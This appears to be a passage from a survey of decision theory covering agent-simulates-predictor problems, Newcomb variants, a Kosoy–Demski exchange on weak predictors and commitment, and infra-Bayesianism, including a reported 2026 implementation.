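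According to the original paper on the theory, an agent choosing the best strategy according to an embedder would do at least as well as every strategy on its list. The write-up gives a counterexample. A predictor works out which of two boxes this particular kind of agent would take, then puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10. The agent always finds that the box it didn't take held the money, so it switches unpredictably between them. It values each box at about $500 but gets only about $5 on average. Any other agent can take whichever box has the $1,000. A problem can therefore be unfair even when the payoff depends only on which box an agent takes.

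The theory's developers set it aside for a while because they thought two such agents would crash in Chicken. The write-up disputes this, on the grounds that they had confused an agent that has three embedders with one that has a single embedder. In the discussion that followed, the inventor described another embedder that might still lead an agent never to swerve. Whether the agent can use it seems to depend on whether embedders may give different payoffs to two programs that always act alike.

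Nisan Stiennon's *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) is closer to policy selection. Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics about a group while limiting what they reveal about any one member. Stiennon proposed that the agent keep its early beliefs about what each action leads to, and add later knowledge only about matters it considered independent of the action at that early stage. The agent would then learn other facts without learning the prediction in a way that made its action seem irrelevant. Stiennon later marked the proposal as seriously flawed.

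### Whether very weak predictors should count

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that agent-simulates-predictor is a fair problem when the predictor relies on logic alone. She once joked about a predictor whose only line of code tells it to defect, with a comment that reads "I am defecting only because I know you will defect." The comment has no effect on the program, and Kosoy asked, half seriously, how a very weak predictor differs from this one. Demski agreed that an agent should ignore a sufficiently weak predictor. He was also willing to replace the purely logical versions of the problem with versions in which the parties learn from experience.

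They agreed about some of those versions. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, Kosoy expects the agent to discover that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled, and so to one-box. If the predictor analyses the agent's code and ignores its choices, she expects the agent to settle on two-boxing.

Demski then asked about an agent that cares little about future rounds. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. One-boxing costs $1,000 now and brings $1,000,000 in the next round, so two-boxing is better only if a dollar in the next round is worth less than a tenth of a cent today. Kosoy said that an agent this impatient should two-box, because it prefers the immediate gain. If it could make a commitment visible to the predictor, it would commit to one-boxing in the next round and still take both boxes in this one.

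Demski accepted this for a predictor whose first guess is arbitrary. But he asked Kosoy to imagine a case where both parties have time to think before the first round and the predictor is likely to be right from the start. A predictable one-boxer would then get more than a two-boxer even in the first round, so impatience couldn't justify two-boxing.

Kosoy objected that a much more powerful agent could compute the prediction and do the opposite, so one can't also assume that the predictor will be right. Demski replied, much as Nesov did, that the agent has no reason to defy the prediction. Kosoy's other question, how the agent would know that the predictor is right in the first round, is harder to answer. If the agent has learned this by meeting many other predictors, it will also have learned that one-boxing gets the box filled.

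Demski responded by treating a decision as something that takes time. A slow predictor can't follow all of the agent's reasoning, but it can see a commitment that the agent makes early. The agent could spend part of its time practising on smaller problems of the same kind and discover that deciding early sometimes leads to a better outcome. If it discovers this too late, it probably can't do better than two-box.

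Kosoy found this reasonable and described how a learning agent might do it. The agent is connected to a computer that can run programs for it. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs more computation than the predictor can do. In that case, the predictor may assume that the agent will two-box. The agent can learn the rule that if it runs no such program and one-boxes, the box will be full, which guarantees it $1,000,000. It could also learn exactly how the predictor responds to each possible state of the agent, but it still wouldn't know which state it will be in, so this would guarantee only the $1,000. Kosoy's agent relies on the rule with the highest guarantee, so it learns to one-box.

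Here the agent learns from experience when to stop thinking, so nobody has to choose f. But the agent needs repeated rounds to learn, and it has to treat running a program as an action that could affect its payoff. Kosoy also suggested that an agent could make commitments for a limited period, perhaps one whose length it chooses. Demski still hoped for a method that needed no arbitrary time limit.

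### What infra-Bayesianism claims

Kosoy has since developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of the usual single distribution. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan 2021), she gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. An agent can adopt this as a hypothesis without assigning probabilities to the other bits, which may be too hard for it to compute. It then judges each policy by the worst expected result the hypothesis allows.

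Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and a very large class of similar problems, and that it gives updateless decision theory its first complete mathematical form. Her claim about Newcomb's problem doesn't settle what to do about a weak predictor, because the predictor she describes is powerful enough to simulate the agent. She also argues that we can't predict anyone who is predicting us, but in agent-simulates-predictor the agent predicts the predictor that is predicting it.

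In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent, which handles simple decisions with finitely many outcomes. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps track of what its policy would have earned in them, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent discards them. This lets its later choices agree with the plan it would have made at the start, as an updateless agent's choices do.

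Aryal and colleagues report that the agent chooses the best strategy in Newcomb's problem with a highly accurate predictor and does better there than agents using classical decision theories. They tested the ordinary problem. To test agent-simulates-predictor, they would also have to let the agent compute the prediction before it chose.
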